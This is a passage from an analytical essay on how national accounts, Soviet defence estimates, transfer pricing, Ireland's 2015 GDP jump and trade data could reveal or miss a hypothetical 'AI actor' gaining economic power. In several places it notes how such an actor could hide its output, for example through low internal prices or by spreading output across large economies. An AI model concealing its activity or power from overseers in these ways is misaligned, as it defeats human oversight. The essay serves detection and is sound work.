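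Such corrections are hard to make. For hospital care, British statisticians have used patients' survival, waiting times and expected gain in healthy years of life. For schools they have used examination results, but a pupil's results at sixteen also depend on ten earlier years of teaching, so the ONS attributed only 30% of them to the final year. By the 2025 review, quality adjustments covered 55% of British public services by volume. Not all of these adjustments are included in GDP. Under European rules, statisticians should not adjust non-market output in the national accounts for quality changes, partly to keep countries' figures consistent.

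It is also not always clear what to count. If a school splits a class of thirty in two and hires a second teacher, the pupils may be getting more education, better education or neither. Police officers prevent crimes, control crowds and look for missing people, often together with other agencies. Some services are most valuable when nothing happens. A fire brigade that attends fewer fires is not obviously producing less, since people also benefit from knowing that it is ready to come. The review asks, without answering, whether citizens would feel better defended if Britain bought another nuclear submarine.

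Readiness matters particularly for economic power because an AI actor might hold a large reserve of robots or computing that it could use against a rival or withdraw from a customer. Counting completed tasks would miss this reserve. Valuing output at cost, though cruder, would at least include the equipment.

Another difficulty is that an index of output still depends on costs if it weights each activity by its cost. A programme that helps people stop smoking costs less than cancer surgery, so if the programme succeeds and fewer people need surgery, the index may record a fall in output. The 2025 review recommends that, where there is good evidence, statisticians value prevention by the cost of the treatment it makes unnecessary, but it keeps cost as the default because in many cases there is no practical alternative.

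These objections are stronger for some parts of an AI actor than for others. Robots, chips and power stations are relatively easy to count, and engineers can measure what they do. The output of a research division is much harder to measure. A million answers from this year's model may be worth far more than a million from last year's, but if the company uses them only internally, no sale price reflects the difference.

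### The same schools, four different numbers

The pandemic tested these methods when schools in most rich countries closed in spring 2020 and taught pupils at home. Statistical offices had to decide how much education was still taking place. The ONS and the OECD compared practice in nine countries and found that estimates for the second quarter of the year differed widely.

| Country | What statisticians counted | Adjustment for the closures | Change in education output |
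|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Pupils | Reduced for remote learning and for teaching by parents | −38.8% |
| Canada | Hours worked by staff | Survey of hours lost, mainly after layoffs of support staff | −10.8% |
| Norway | Number of staff | Temporary reduction for the switch to remote learning | −5.8% |
| Australia | Pupils | None | +0.2% |

Britain and Australia both start from pupil numbers when measuring education output (Office for National Statistics, *How different countries have measured the output of public services*, 2022), and both moved to remote learning. The 39-percentage-point gap between their figures came largely from different judgements about how much a lesson at home is worth, although the pandemic was also more severe in Britain. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, advised its members to count remote teaching the same way as teaching in person, and most European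 countries made no correction for it.

When output is estimated from the number of employees, it doesn't fall as long as people keep their jobs, even if they can do little work. Spain estimated quarterly output in health and education this way. Its public-sector workers mostly kept their jobs, so the combined recorded output of public administration, education and health rose slightly despite many deaths and widespread disruption. Heavy automation would produce the opposite error, because recorded output would fall with staff numbers while the amount of work done increased.

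It is less clear how much this distorted GDP as a whole. British GDP fell by 9.5 percentage points more than German GDP in that quarter, and the ONS concluded that differences in method had complicated comparisons between countries. A later OECD working paper, *Comparability of economic growth estimates during COVID‑19*, used data up to 2023 from more countries. It found that the choice of method affected comparisons of health care, but found no such effect for education or total growth. The two results could both be right if the countries' education figures differed mainly because of the special adjustments, since any comparison of basic methods would put Britain and Australia in the same group. The distortion of total GDP is also limited because public services are only about a fifth of a typical rich economy and most of the rest is valued using market prices. Market prices would not limit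 the distortion in this way in an economy where an AI actor kept most of the output instead of selling it.

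## How did outsiders measure the Soviet economy, whose planners set its prices?

Outsiders measured the Soviet economy by counting what it made and replacing official prices with their own. They counted weapons fairly well, but they never agreed on what those weapons cost the country. The Soviet state owned almost all industry, planned what factories made and set the prices they charged each other. It is the largest historical case of an actor that produced for itself at prices it chose. It also hid its military production, which outsiders most wanted to measure.

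### What a rouble price left out

In a market economy, a shortage of steel raises its price, and buyers who can manage with less buy less. Soviet planners allocated steel to factories by the tonne, and its price could stay the same however scarce it became. A turnover tax, mainly on consumer goods, pushed some prices far above cost, while subsidies kept others below it. Prices also did not include a consistent charge for the use of capital and land.

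Money still mattered under Soviet planning. Harrison (2003) explains in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* that supply plans did not settle who finally got general-purpose goods such as fuel and building materials, so the size of each budget helped decide it. Subsidies to arms makers and their suppliers meant that a rouble of defence spending bought more machinery than a rouble of civilian spending. In 1988 the military paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons and equipment. Harrison uses the economist Dmitri Steinberg's figures to add 44.7 billion in subsidies, for a full cost of 78.9 billion, so the state recorded its weapons at less than half of what they cost to make.

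The published defence budget was even less informative. It stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles a year in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1980 that was 2.8% of gross national product (GNP), an older measure that differed little from GDP for the Soviet Union. Two former senior officials later explained that the government had moved the cost of weapons and military research to a budget heading for developing the national economy.

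### Rebuilding prices from wages and capital

Abram Bergson, an American economist, had run the Russian division of the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency. His *Soviet National Income and Product in 1937* (1953) set out a method, now known as adjusted factor cost, for replacing Soviet prices with values closer to cost. The method subtracts turnover tax from the official price and adds subsidies. It then replaces the recorded profit with a uniform interest charge on capital and adds a rent for land.

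Suppose a cloth mill uses capital worth 125 and a machine works uses capital worth 375. The example ignores land, wear and purchased materials.

| | Cloth | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Official price | 100 | 60 |
| Turnover tax | −50 | 0 |
| Subsidy | 0 | +20 |
| Recorded profit | −10 | −10 |
| Interest on capital at 8% | +10 | +30 |
| Adjusted factor cost | 50 | 100 |

At official prices, machines make up 37.5% of output. At adjusted factor cost they make up two-thirds, although nothing about production has changed.

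Adjusting prices cannot correct bad data, however. Bergson estimated that the economy grew by 11.9% a year between 1928 and 1937, against an official claim of 16.7%. Rosefielde (2003) points out in *Tea Leaves and Productivity* that the adjusted prices do not explain this gap, which Bergson attributed mainly to how official statistics priced new goods. Bergson also argued in 1953 that Soviet officials seldom invented figures outright, though he conceded that almost all the known defects made the economy look stronger. According to Rosefielde, he accepted the official defence budget as accurate until intelligence in 1975 showed that it was not. Revaluing reported output could not reveal weapons that officials had left out of the figures.

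Pfouts and Rosefielde (1995), in *Neoclassical Norms and the Valuation of National Product in the Soviet Union*, argue that adjusted factor cost cannot reliably supply the prices needed to measure what an economy could produce. Those prices should reflect how much of one product the economy must give up to make more of another. One reason to doubt the method is that it counts wages as output even when labor is wasted, as when a machine factory employs twice as many people as it needs. Today's national accounts have the same weakness where they value output at cost.

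### Counting weapons, then pricing them

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built on Bergson's work to estimate Soviet GNP. For defence it discarded official figures and used what NATO (1968) called the building-block approach. Analysts estimated from intelligence how many soldiers, tanks, missiles and other items the Soviet Union had or bought in a year. They multiplied each quantity by its estimated dollar price and added the results. To get a total in roubles, they applied Soviet prices where they knew them and converted the dollar values where they did not.

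Analysts used the dollar total to compare Soviet forces with American ones. They divided the rouble total by GNP to get defence's share of the economy, which they called the burden. Soviet conscripts were cheaper relative to machinery than American soldiers were, so the choice of currency could reverse a comparison, as in this invented example.

| | Soviet force | American force |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 4 |
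| Tanks | 2 | 5 |
| Value in dollars (soldier 20, tank 30) | 260 | 230 |
| Value in roubles (soldier 5, tank 50) | 150 | 270 |

The Soviet force is 13% larger than the American one when both are valued at dollar prices, but 44% smaller when both are valued at rouble prices. Each force looks larger at the other country's prices because each country uses more of what is relatively cheap at home.

The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* valued Soviet defence activities in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued for years that dollar prices biased such comparisons. The estimated share of Soviet GNP spent on defence also depended on the prices used. *Many Burdens of Defense*, another CIA paper, reported estimates of about 8% in rouble prices and 11% in dollar prices.

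### The 1976 revision

For years the CIA thought defence took a modest share of the Soviet economy. In *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), the agency's director put military and space spending at 20.4 billion roubles, or about $56 billion. According to a Department of Defense (1975) document, past CIA studies had put defence at 6 to 8% of GNP, but its author thought 10 to 20% much more likely.

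In *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, the CIA described a "GNP paradox": the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military programmes were at least as large, yet the two countries seemed to spend similar shares of GNP on defence. At common prices, the Soviet share should have been at least twice the American share.

In May 1976 the CIA published new estimates. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the change in constant 1970 prices:

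| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 1970, billion roubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Defence spending in 1975, billion roubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP since 1970 | under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90% of the increase in the CIA's rouble estimate of Soviet military spending came from a new understanding of rouble prices and costs, and about 10% from the discovery of larger programmes. Larger programmes would therefore account for only 2 or 3 billion of the 21 to 26 billion roubles added for 1975. The CIA kept its view of the size and capabilities of Soviet forces, and its dollar estimates hardly changed.

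Soviet arms production was less efficient than the CIA had assumed. If an economy produces 1,000 and its weapons account for 70 of that, the burden is 7%. If making those weapons actually takes 70% more labour and materials than assumed, the burden is about 12%, although the quantity of weapons is the same.

The CIA and its critics disagree about how the agency came to revise its prices for Soviet weapons. Intelligence sources had supplied a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, far above the CIA's own. The agency maintained that it was already repricing the weapons and would have reached the new estimate anyway. Critics suspected that it had worked backwards from the Soviet figure. Noren, who helped produce the CIA's estimates, reports that officials in Washington lost confidence in the estimates just as better technical surveillance was improving the counts of Soviet forces.

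### Was even the new share too low?

The estimates kept rising. A later CIA series in 1982 prices, which Rosefielde reproduces, put defence at 15.5% of GNP in 1975, roughly double the CIA's pre-revision estimate for that year. By 1980 the rival estimates that Harrison collected ranged even more widely.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high | 107 | 17.3% |
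| William Lee, high | 106 | 17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

William Lee, a former CIA employee, and Steven Rosefielde were the agency's most persistent critics. They argued that its list of building blocks was incomplete, that it underestimated improvements in the quality of weapons, and that nobody outside the agency could check its prices. Lee instead took the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted everything that went to civilian users, and treated the rest as weapons. A document from 1937 shows that Soviet officials knew published industry figures could reveal arms production. The method's weakness is that a small percentage error in output or civilian uses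 can cause a large percentage error in the estimate for weapons. If machinery output is 100 and civilian uses are 80, weapons are 20, but an error of 5% in civilian uses changes the figure for weapons by 20%.

Other critics thought the CIA's estimate of the whole economy was much too high. Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics* reviews a book from a 1988 conference whose participants believed that Soviet GNP was perhaps only a third of the American level. If it was a third rather than a half, a military effort that the CIA put at 15% of GNP would have taken 22.5%.

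Official disclosures did not settle the argument. In March 1989 the Soviet defence minister still put defence spending at 3% of GNP. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, admitted to 9%, while US intelligence kept to 15 to 17%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Gorbachev's figure valued weapons at subsidised prices. Steinberg questioned Soviet statisticians and former defence managers about hidden costs in 1990 and 1991, and the highest total he could reach for 1989 was 133 billion roubles, or about 14% of GNP. This supports the CIA's later estimates better than either the Soviet figure or the highest Western ones.

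A photocopy of what appears to be a secret Soviet report puts defence spending in 1980 at 166 billion roubles, over 50% more than the highest estimate in the table. But its figures are suspiciously neat, with spending rising by exactly 6.36 billion roubles three years in a row. Harrison scored its authenticity at 21 out of 40, about the score that tossing a coin would give.

The CIA's defenders have a better case on growth than on the defence burden. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) questions the common charge that economists and the CIA failed to see Soviet economic decline. Noren says the agency found that industrial growth had slowed from 8.6% a year in 1956–59 to 6.7% in 1960–63, when official claims were about two points higher. He also calls its growth forecasts remarkably accurate, but he judges them against the agency's own later estimates, so his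 comparison would miss any error common to both. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* defends the agency but concedes that trying to tell growth of 2.0% from growth of 2.5% was false precision.

### Counts, values and power

Physical counts proved more accurate than values in the 1976 revision, which raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces in 1975 by more than half but barely changed the estimate of the forces themselves. The counts were sometimes wrong, however. In the late 1970s the CIA kept reporting that defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year, and it did not conclude until 1982 and 1983 that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975. Because these estimates used constant prices, the error was largely in the quantities. According to Noren, senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the correction, which came in the middle of President Reagan's military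 build-up.

A correct count can also mislead. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union produced far more steel than the United States, yet steel shortages held back its five-year plan because the economy's needs grew even faster than production. Ranking the two countries by tonnes of steel would have put the Soviet Union ahead without revealing the shortage. Physical indicators of AI, such as numbers of chips, could mislead in the same way.

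The defence share of GNP measured what the military cost the economy, which is a poor guide to what the military could do. Rosefielde and Lee both arrived at rouble totals for defence spending close to the CIA's, but they disagreed about Soviet strength in ways that the size of the burden could not settle. Rosefielde concluded that the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability by the 1980s, while Lee concluded that the Soviet economy was near its limit and that America could win an arms race.

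The share also rises with inefficiency. For an AI actor, the error would probably be in the opposite direction, because output valued at cost shrinks as production gets cheaper.

### Where the comparison fails

A rival's intelligence services watched the Soviet Union constantly. By 2001 the CIA had declassified 215 of its publications on Soviet civil industry and 155 on energy. It also had satellites, defectors and a large budget. A statistical office relies mainly on what companies report, and a government might not put this much effort into watching a company, especially one based in its own country. But a government can compel a company in its own country to open its books, which the CIA could never do to a Soviet ministry.

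AI may also be harder to observe and price than Soviet weapons were. Tanks and missile silos are visible from above, and analysts could use the prices of similar American weapons. A data centre can look the same from outside whatever the AI model inside is doing, and if no other company has a comparable model, analysts have no similar product whose price they can use.

Even Soviet prices were somewhat constrained by real conditions, because workers could leave their jobs. After the war, as Harrison notes, factories had to pay civilian workers enough to keep them, so wages partly reflected workers' choices. Bergson's method relied on those wages. An AI actor with hardly any employees would lack this constraint on its prices, because robots cannot leave if their owner sets their price too low.

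## Can an actor move its recorded output by choosing its internal prices?

A corporate group can raise recorded output in one country and lower it in another by changing what its branches charge each other, without moving any workers or machines. Unlike Soviet planners, who set prices inside one country, a multinational company sets prices between countries, and those prices help determine which country's GDP includes its output. The world total stays the same as long as outsiders buy the final product.

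### One company in two countries

Suppose an AI company's branch in country A develops a model. Its branch in country B holds the rights to the model and sells AI services to outside customers for 1,000. B pays A to use the model, and head office sets the price. Neither branch buys anything else.

| | B pays A 900 | B pays A 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added in A | 900 | 110 |
| of which wages | 100 | 100 |
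| of which profit | 800 | 10 |
| Value added in B | 100 | 890 |
| of which wages | 10 | 10 |
| of which profit | 90 | 880 |
| World total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If head office cuts the payment from 900 to 110, A's value added falls by 88% and B's becomes almost nine times as large. Customers still pay 1,000, the same engineers work in the same offices, and the same owner controls both branches.

The price also distorts workers' share of value added, which economists watch for signs of automation. In A that share rises from 11% to 91%. Someone looking only at A's figures would conclude that the model earned very little and that the staff received nearly all of the value added.

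Gross national income (GNI) is harder to move. It is GDP plus what a country's residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. If residents of A own the company, its profit in B counts as A's income even if the money stays there. A's GNI from this business is therefore 990 at either price (900 plus 90, or 110 plus 880), and B's is 10.

Internal prices can have the same effect within one country. If A and B were a software company and a robot maker in the same group, the price one charged the other would determine how much value added each industry appeared to produce.

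When a group keeps what it makes, its internal prices can change recorded world GDP. Suppose subsidiary A builds robots without outside inputs and sells them to subsidiary B, which keeps them as equipment. At a price of 180, A's output and B's investment are both 180, and the robots add 180 to world GDP. If head office sets the price at 60 and statisticians accept it, the same robots add only 60. An AI actor that built mainly for itself could therefore lower its total recorded output worldwide by setting low internal prices, if statisticians accepted them.

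### What would a stranger have paid?

Tax authorities try to limit how freely companies set internal prices. The arm's-length rule requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. When a manufacturer sells bolts to its own branch, an inspector can look up what other buyers pay for similar bolts.

A unique AI model has no comparable sale. In the example, A would charge a stranger at least its costs of 100, and a stranger in B's position could pay up to 990, so both 110 and 900 are within the range. Standard pricing methods can also produce either price. Adding 10% to A's costs gives 110, while letting B keep an ordinary seller's margin of 10% of sales gives 900.

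Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2022), in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement*, ask how Apple should value the iPhone technology and brand that its staff develop in the United States and its foreign subsidiaries use. Nobody trades these assets on an organised market, so an outsider can hardly judge whether Apple's valuation is correct. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, add that tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce the rule on internal prices, and that the rule is often not well defined for intangible assets, even in principle.

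Company A can also sell the rights to company B outright at a low price, perhaps before anyone knows how good the model is. After the sale, B owes A nothing, and the revenue from the model counts as B's.

If branch A borrows from branch B at a high interest rate, taxable profit moves from A to B. But value added is calculated before interest is deducted, so A's contribution to GDP stays the same.

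The prices of physical goods are easier to check, because a company often sells the same product to its own branches and to unrelated buyers. Davies, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, compared the two prices using data on almost all French exporters in 1999. Prices to branches in ten tax havens were on average 11% below arm's-length prices. For other destinations, they found almost no evidence of tax avoidance. About 450 companies accounted for over 90% of the exports to branches in those havens, and the underpricing cost France about 1% of its corporate tax revenue.

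A discount of 11% is small compared with the 88% fall in the model's price in the example. But inspectors can find comparable sales for many physical goods, which limits how far a company can distort their prices. The French data are good evidence that large companies distort internal prices when they profit from it, but they provide little evidence about how far a company could distort the price of an AI model.

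### American profits recorded abroad

Guvenen and colleagues illustrate the effect on GDP with round numbers for an iPhone. Suppose the phone sells outside the United States for $750 and costs $250 to make in Asia. If Apple's staff in California created everything that makes customers pay the extra $500, it should count toward US GDP. If Apple has transferred the rights to an Irish subsidiary, the $500 counts toward Irish GDP instead.

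To estimate how much output the US accounts were missing, the economists used confidential surveys in which American multinationals report on their operations worldwide. They added up each group's profit and divided it again among its branches, giving equal weight to wages, physical capital and accumulated research:

branch's profit = group's profit × (share of wages + share of physical capital + share of research) ÷ 3

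In the two-country example, A pays 91% of the wages. If it also has half of the physical capital and all of the research, the average of its three shares is 80%, so it would get 715 of the 890 in profit. Its value added would be 815, even if B had paid it only 110.

By this method, an average of 38% of the income that official statistics attributed to American direct investment abroad between 1982 and 2016 belonged in US GDP. Guvenen and colleagues found that the misattributed income was small until the late 1990s, peaked at $189 billion in 2010 and fell to $140 billion by 2016. At the peak, the correction added about 1.7% to the output of American business. In research-intensive industries it added as much as 6.6%.

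Most of the slowdown in American productivity growth that began in 2004 remains after this correction. If companies record a growing share of their output abroad, measured productivity growth at home will be too low, but adding the profits back raises annual growth between 2004 and 2010 by only 0.13 percentage points. The effect on labour's share of income is larger, because the correction adds profits but no wages. Between 1987 and 2008, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points more than official figures showed, and by 2.6 points more in the part of manufacturing that includes electronics and computers.

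These errors are small for the economy as a whole but concentrated in the industries where an AI actor would probably operate. Anyone who used the official labour share to look for automation in electronics would have underestimated the shift from wages to profits.

The estimates also depend on how one divides the profit. Over 2000 to 2016, the correction adds $1.78 trillion to US GDP if it divides profit by wages alone and $2.73 trillion if it divides profit by research spending alone. The choice would matter more for an AI company with few employees, because its wages would not reliably show where it creates value. If AI models did most of its research, its research spending would go mainly to computing, which the company could place wherever electricity was cheap.

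Some profit shifting is easy to spot because the subsidiaries that receive the profit have few workers. In 2012, American-owned companies in Bermuda had $156 million of assets per employee, compared with $1.2 million in Canada. A shortage of workers would be a less useful clue for an automated company, which might have very few workers at its real factories too.

### The global estimate and its critics

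*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) used this kind of clue to estimate profit shifting by all the world's multinationals. In 2015, foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local companies there reported about 50 cents. The economists assumed that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting. If foreign-owned companies pay $10 in wages and report $80 of profit, the method treats $5 of that profit as earned in Ireland and $75 as shifted in from elsewhere.

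They estimated that companies worldwide shifted $616 billion to tax havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries. Some of this moved through loans and so did not distort GDP. An update by Gidron and colleagues put the share at 34% in 2023. The share peaked just before a US tax reform took effect in 2018, and American companies account for the whole decline since then.

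The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study treated competition between countries over tax rates as tax evasion. The think tank compared the companies to rich New Yorkers who move to Florida. Detecting economic power depends on whether the activity moved with the profit, not on whether the practice is legal. People who move to Florida live there, but Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in how much capital companies used could explain at most 10% of the excess profitability in tax havens.

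Blouin and Robinson (2020) raise a more serious problem in *Double counting accounting*. They argue that researchers have overstated profit shifting because they misunderstood how US data treat subsidiaries owned by other subsidiaries. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns a company in Bermuda that earns 100. If the Dutch company also reports that 100 as income from its subsidiary, a researcher who adds up both companies' profits gets 200.

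Double counting can greatly inflate these estimates. Guvenen and colleagues' estimate for 2012 is $144 billion, but it would have been $290 billion without their adjustment for indirectly owned subsidiaries. Gidron and colleagues say the global method avoids the problem because it relies on national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned companies, which do not count the same profit twice. For 2015, the two methods give fairly similar results for the United States, at $157 billion for American multinationals alone and $143 billion for all multinationals. The critics have given good reason to distrust some older estimates, but the methods behind these two correct for double counting or avoid it.

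The global method has a different weakness for an AI actor, because it treats unusually high profit per dollar of wages as a sign that the profit came from another country. A company that had automated most of its work would have unusually high profit relative to wages everywhere, including where it really produced.

### How Ireland grew by 26% in a year

On 12 July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Connolly (2017), in *Global Production and Economic Globalization*, writes that the figure startled journalists at the press conference. Economists had expected 7.8%, close to the CSO's earlier estimate. Employment had not jumped, and there had been no comparable boom in new factories or machines.

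A few multinationals had moved assets worth about €300 billion, mainly intellectual property, into their Irish companies. In some cases a whole company became Irish, along with everything it owned. Tax was one reason. Ireland was closing a loophole, but it let companies deduct the cost of intellectual property from their taxable income, even if they had bought it from another branch of the same group. The OECD was also pressing countries to tax profits where companies did business, which encouraged companies to hold their patents where they had real staff and operations.

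GDP rose because, after the transfer, the Irish companies kept the income from products that other companies were making for them abroad. The transfer itself added nothing to GDP, because nobody had produced the assets that year.

This arrangement is called contract manufacturing. Suppose an Irish company sells a phone for 750. It buys the parts abroad and pays a contractor in Asia to assemble them, for a total of 250. The phone goes straight to a customer in a third country. Under the SNA, the producer is the company that owns the product, not the one that makes it, so the sale counts as an Irish export even though the phone never enters Ireland. Nvidia also uses contractors, who make its chips in Taiwan.

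| | Rights held abroad | Rights held in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the phone | 750 | 750 |
| Parts and assembly | −250 | −250 |
| Royalty to another branch | −450 | 0 |
| Value added in Ireland | 50 | 500 |

Before the technology rights moved to Ireland, Irish companies paid other branches royalties that cancelled out most of the income from contract manufacturing. Those payments stopped after the move, though the contractor in Asia still did the same work for the same money.

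The effect was large enough to change Ireland's trade balance. Khder, Montornès and Ragache (2020), in *Irish GDP Growth in 2015*, report that exports under such arrangements rose by €60 billion between 2014 and 2015, more than two-thirds of the total increase in goods exports. According to Connolly, the country's trade surplus doubled from €35 billion to €70 billion.

### Why Irish national income rose too

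Irish GNI rose by 24.1%, even though foreigners owned the companies and most of the extra profit should have counted as foreign income, as B's profit did in the two-country example. GNI rose because of depreciation, which that example left out.

Suppose a foreign-owned company in Ireland has 100 left after paying its suppliers and workers, and its patents lose 60 of their value during the year, leaving a profit of 40. Statisticians subtract the 40 when they calculate Ireland's gross national income (GNI), because it belongs to the foreign owner whether or not the company pays it out. They do not subtract the 60, because GNI, like GDP, is measured before depreciation. GDP therefore rises by 100 and GNI by 60, although no Irish resident is better off. Net national income, which does subtract depreciation, stays the same.

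Connolly gives the actual figures, in billions of euros at current prices:

| | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 193.2 | 255.8 | +32.4% |
| GNI | 161.8 | 200.8 | +24.1% |
| Depreciation | 30.9 | 61.6 | +99% |
| Net national income | 130.9 | 139.2 | +6.4% |

Depreciation doubled, and its increase of €31 billion made up most of the €39 billion increase in GNI. Net national income and spending both grew at far more ordinary rates. Khder and colleagues put the rise in Ireland's total consumption at less than 4%.

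National income is therefore harder to distort than GDP, but an actor can still distort it by moving assets that lose value quickly, such as AI models and chips.

### Were the Irish figures wrong?

The OECD defended Ireland's GDP figures, pointing out that GDP would have risen by just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the same intellectual property and used it in the same way. The SNA assigns an asset to its economic owner, the unit that bears the risks and receives the rewards of using it. Legal ownership alone does not determine the economic owner, but the OECD noted that decision-making and control also appeared to have moved to Ireland.

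The OECD also thought statisticians could not replace companies' internal prices with better ones. They would have to do so consistently across the world, using questionable assumptions about where profits belong, and they cannot legally exchange the necessary data on individual companies.

Khder and colleagues are less satisfied with the rules. They point out that it is hard to tell how much freedom a subsidiary has. When the Irish companies received the assets, they also took on liabilities to the rest of the world, which suggests that foreign companies kept ultimate control. Under UN guidance, a parent company may remain the economic owner even after a subsidiary acquires legal title. But if a subsidiary exists mainly to hold intellectual property and statisticians cannot tell who the economic owner is, the guidance recommends following the legal declarations.

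This dispute is about which country should count the output. It matters less for detecting an AI actor, because a parent company that can replace a subsidiary's directors controls the subsidiary's assets regardless of which country's accounts include them.

### Modified national income

The 2015 figures were so hard to use that the CSO asked a group of experts, chaired by the governor of Ireland's central bank, for a better measure. Their February 2017 report proposed a measure called modified GNI. It removes depreciation on intellectual property brought in from abroad and on aircraft owned by leasing companies. It also removes the income of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland, since their undistributed profits would otherwise count as Irish even if most of their shareholders lived elsewhere.

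CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* sets out the adjustments for 2025:

| | Billions of euros |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| GNI | 430.0 |
| Depreciation on imported research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| Modified GNI | 334.0 |

Modified GNI was thus 55% of GDP. The two measures moved in opposite directions in 2023, when GDP fell 3.3% and modified GNI rose about 6%. In 2025, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026), GDP grew 8.0% and modified GNI grew 4.7%. Industries dominated by multinationals produced just over half of the country's value added.

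Irish GDP has remained erratic in 2026. Multinationals had rushed goods to the United States in 2025 to avoid tariffs, and GDP then shrank for two quarters as that export boom reversed, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economic growth stalls slightly in second quarter* (2026). The CSO first estimated that GDP fell by 12.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and later revised the fall to 7.0%. Claffey's *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* (2026) reported that GDP rose by 10.2% in the second quarter while the domestic economy contracted. GDP provisionally grew by 5.5% in the third quarter, again because of multinational exports, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economy grows by 5.5% in GDP terms in third quarter* (2026). In December, The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026) reported that growth was slowing.

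The recent swings came more from the timing of exports than from internal prices. But, like the jump in 2015, they happened because a few companies' decisions can outweigh everything else in the Irish economy.

Modified GNI is a good measure of how the Irish economy is doing apart from its multinationals, because it removes much of what they add. For the same reason, it would be the wrong measure for tracking an AI actor's growth. The adjustments used to calculate it are more informative. A sudden rise in depreciation on imported intellectual property would show that some company had moved valuable assets to Ireland, though not which company or who had developed the assets.

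### A boom in the wrong place

Ireland's recorded GDP jumped in 2015 when a few companies reorganised assets worth more than the country's annual GDP. Anyone watching the figures would have known that something unusual had happened, but they would have looked for it in Ireland, while much of the research and manufacturing behind the new output took place elsewhere. Khder and colleagues could not tell from the available statistics where all the assets had come from, and the CSO would not name the companies.

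The jump was also visible only because Ireland is small. GDP rose by €63 billion at current prices, which was nearly a third of Ireland's economy but would have been about 0.4% of America's. American companies shifted more than twice as much in profits abroad in 2010, and economists needed access to confidential surveys to estimate the amount. An AI actor that wanted to avoid attention could record its output in a large economy, or spread it over several.

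Internal prices cancel out in the combined accounts of the whole group. The company in the two-country example has sales of 1,000 and a profit of 890 whatever B pays A. The US government collects group-wide data on American multinationals, whose worldwide value added Guvenen and colleagues put at $5.22 trillion in 2016. But its surveys do not cover most of what foreign multinationals do outside the United States, so combined accounts would be much harder to compile for a foreign AI actor.

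Outsiders who try to do this from public records get much less. Tørsløv and colleagues tested Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, by comparing the profits of each group's subsidiaries with the profit the whole group reported. They could trace only 17% of multinationals' worldwide profits for 2012. In 2016, Apple's group accounts showed a profit of €55.3 billion, while the profits of all its subsidiaries in the database totaled €2.0 billion.

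## Would trade data show it?

Trade data would show some of the chips, ore and machines an AI actor moves across borders, but could miss the designs and models that give those goods most of their value. US statistics already miss most of what Nvidia adds to the chips it designs, even though the company publishes detailed accounts. But trade records have exposed a hidden economy before. Around 1900, an employee of a Liverpool shipping line worked out from cargo lists and official trade figures that the Congo's rubber must come from forced labour.

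### What crosses a border

Statistical offices get data on goods mainly from the customs declarations that importers and exporters make when goods cross the border. Services do not go through customs, so statisticians usually ask companies what they invoiced foreign customers and what foreign suppliers invoiced them. Licences to use a patent or a design count as services.

An AI actor could direct factories on three continents with almost no recorded trade in services. Suppose an AI company in country A sends a trained model to its own robot factory in country B. The file crosses the border over the internet, without a customs declaration. If the company doesn't invoice the factory, the survey of trade in services won't record the transfer either. If it does, head office chooses the amount, as multinationals do with the royalties that move profit to Ireland. Engineers in A can also run programs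 all day in a data centre that the group owns in B, and whether the trade figures include this will depend on whether the data centre bills them.

Goods that move within a group are easier to see because customs still requires a declaration. US declarations also indicate whether the buyer and seller are related. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S Goods Trade* (2026), trade between related parties was 42.8% of US goods trade in 2025, or $2.38 trillion. The share was 49.0% for imports and 33.1% for exports, and computers and electronic products were the largest category of related-party imports.

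Most related-party trade is probably ordinary business, such as a foreign carmaker shipping cars to its American sales company. If an AI actor took over its foreign suppliers, their shipments to it would start to count as related-party trade, so a rise in that category's share of total trade could be a useful sign. In 2025 the share fell by about one percentage point because trade between unrelated companies grew faster. But the published totals do not name companies, and an actor would have to move roughly $56 billion of yearly trade in-house to raise the share by one point.

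### A chip made for $10,000 and sold for $40,000

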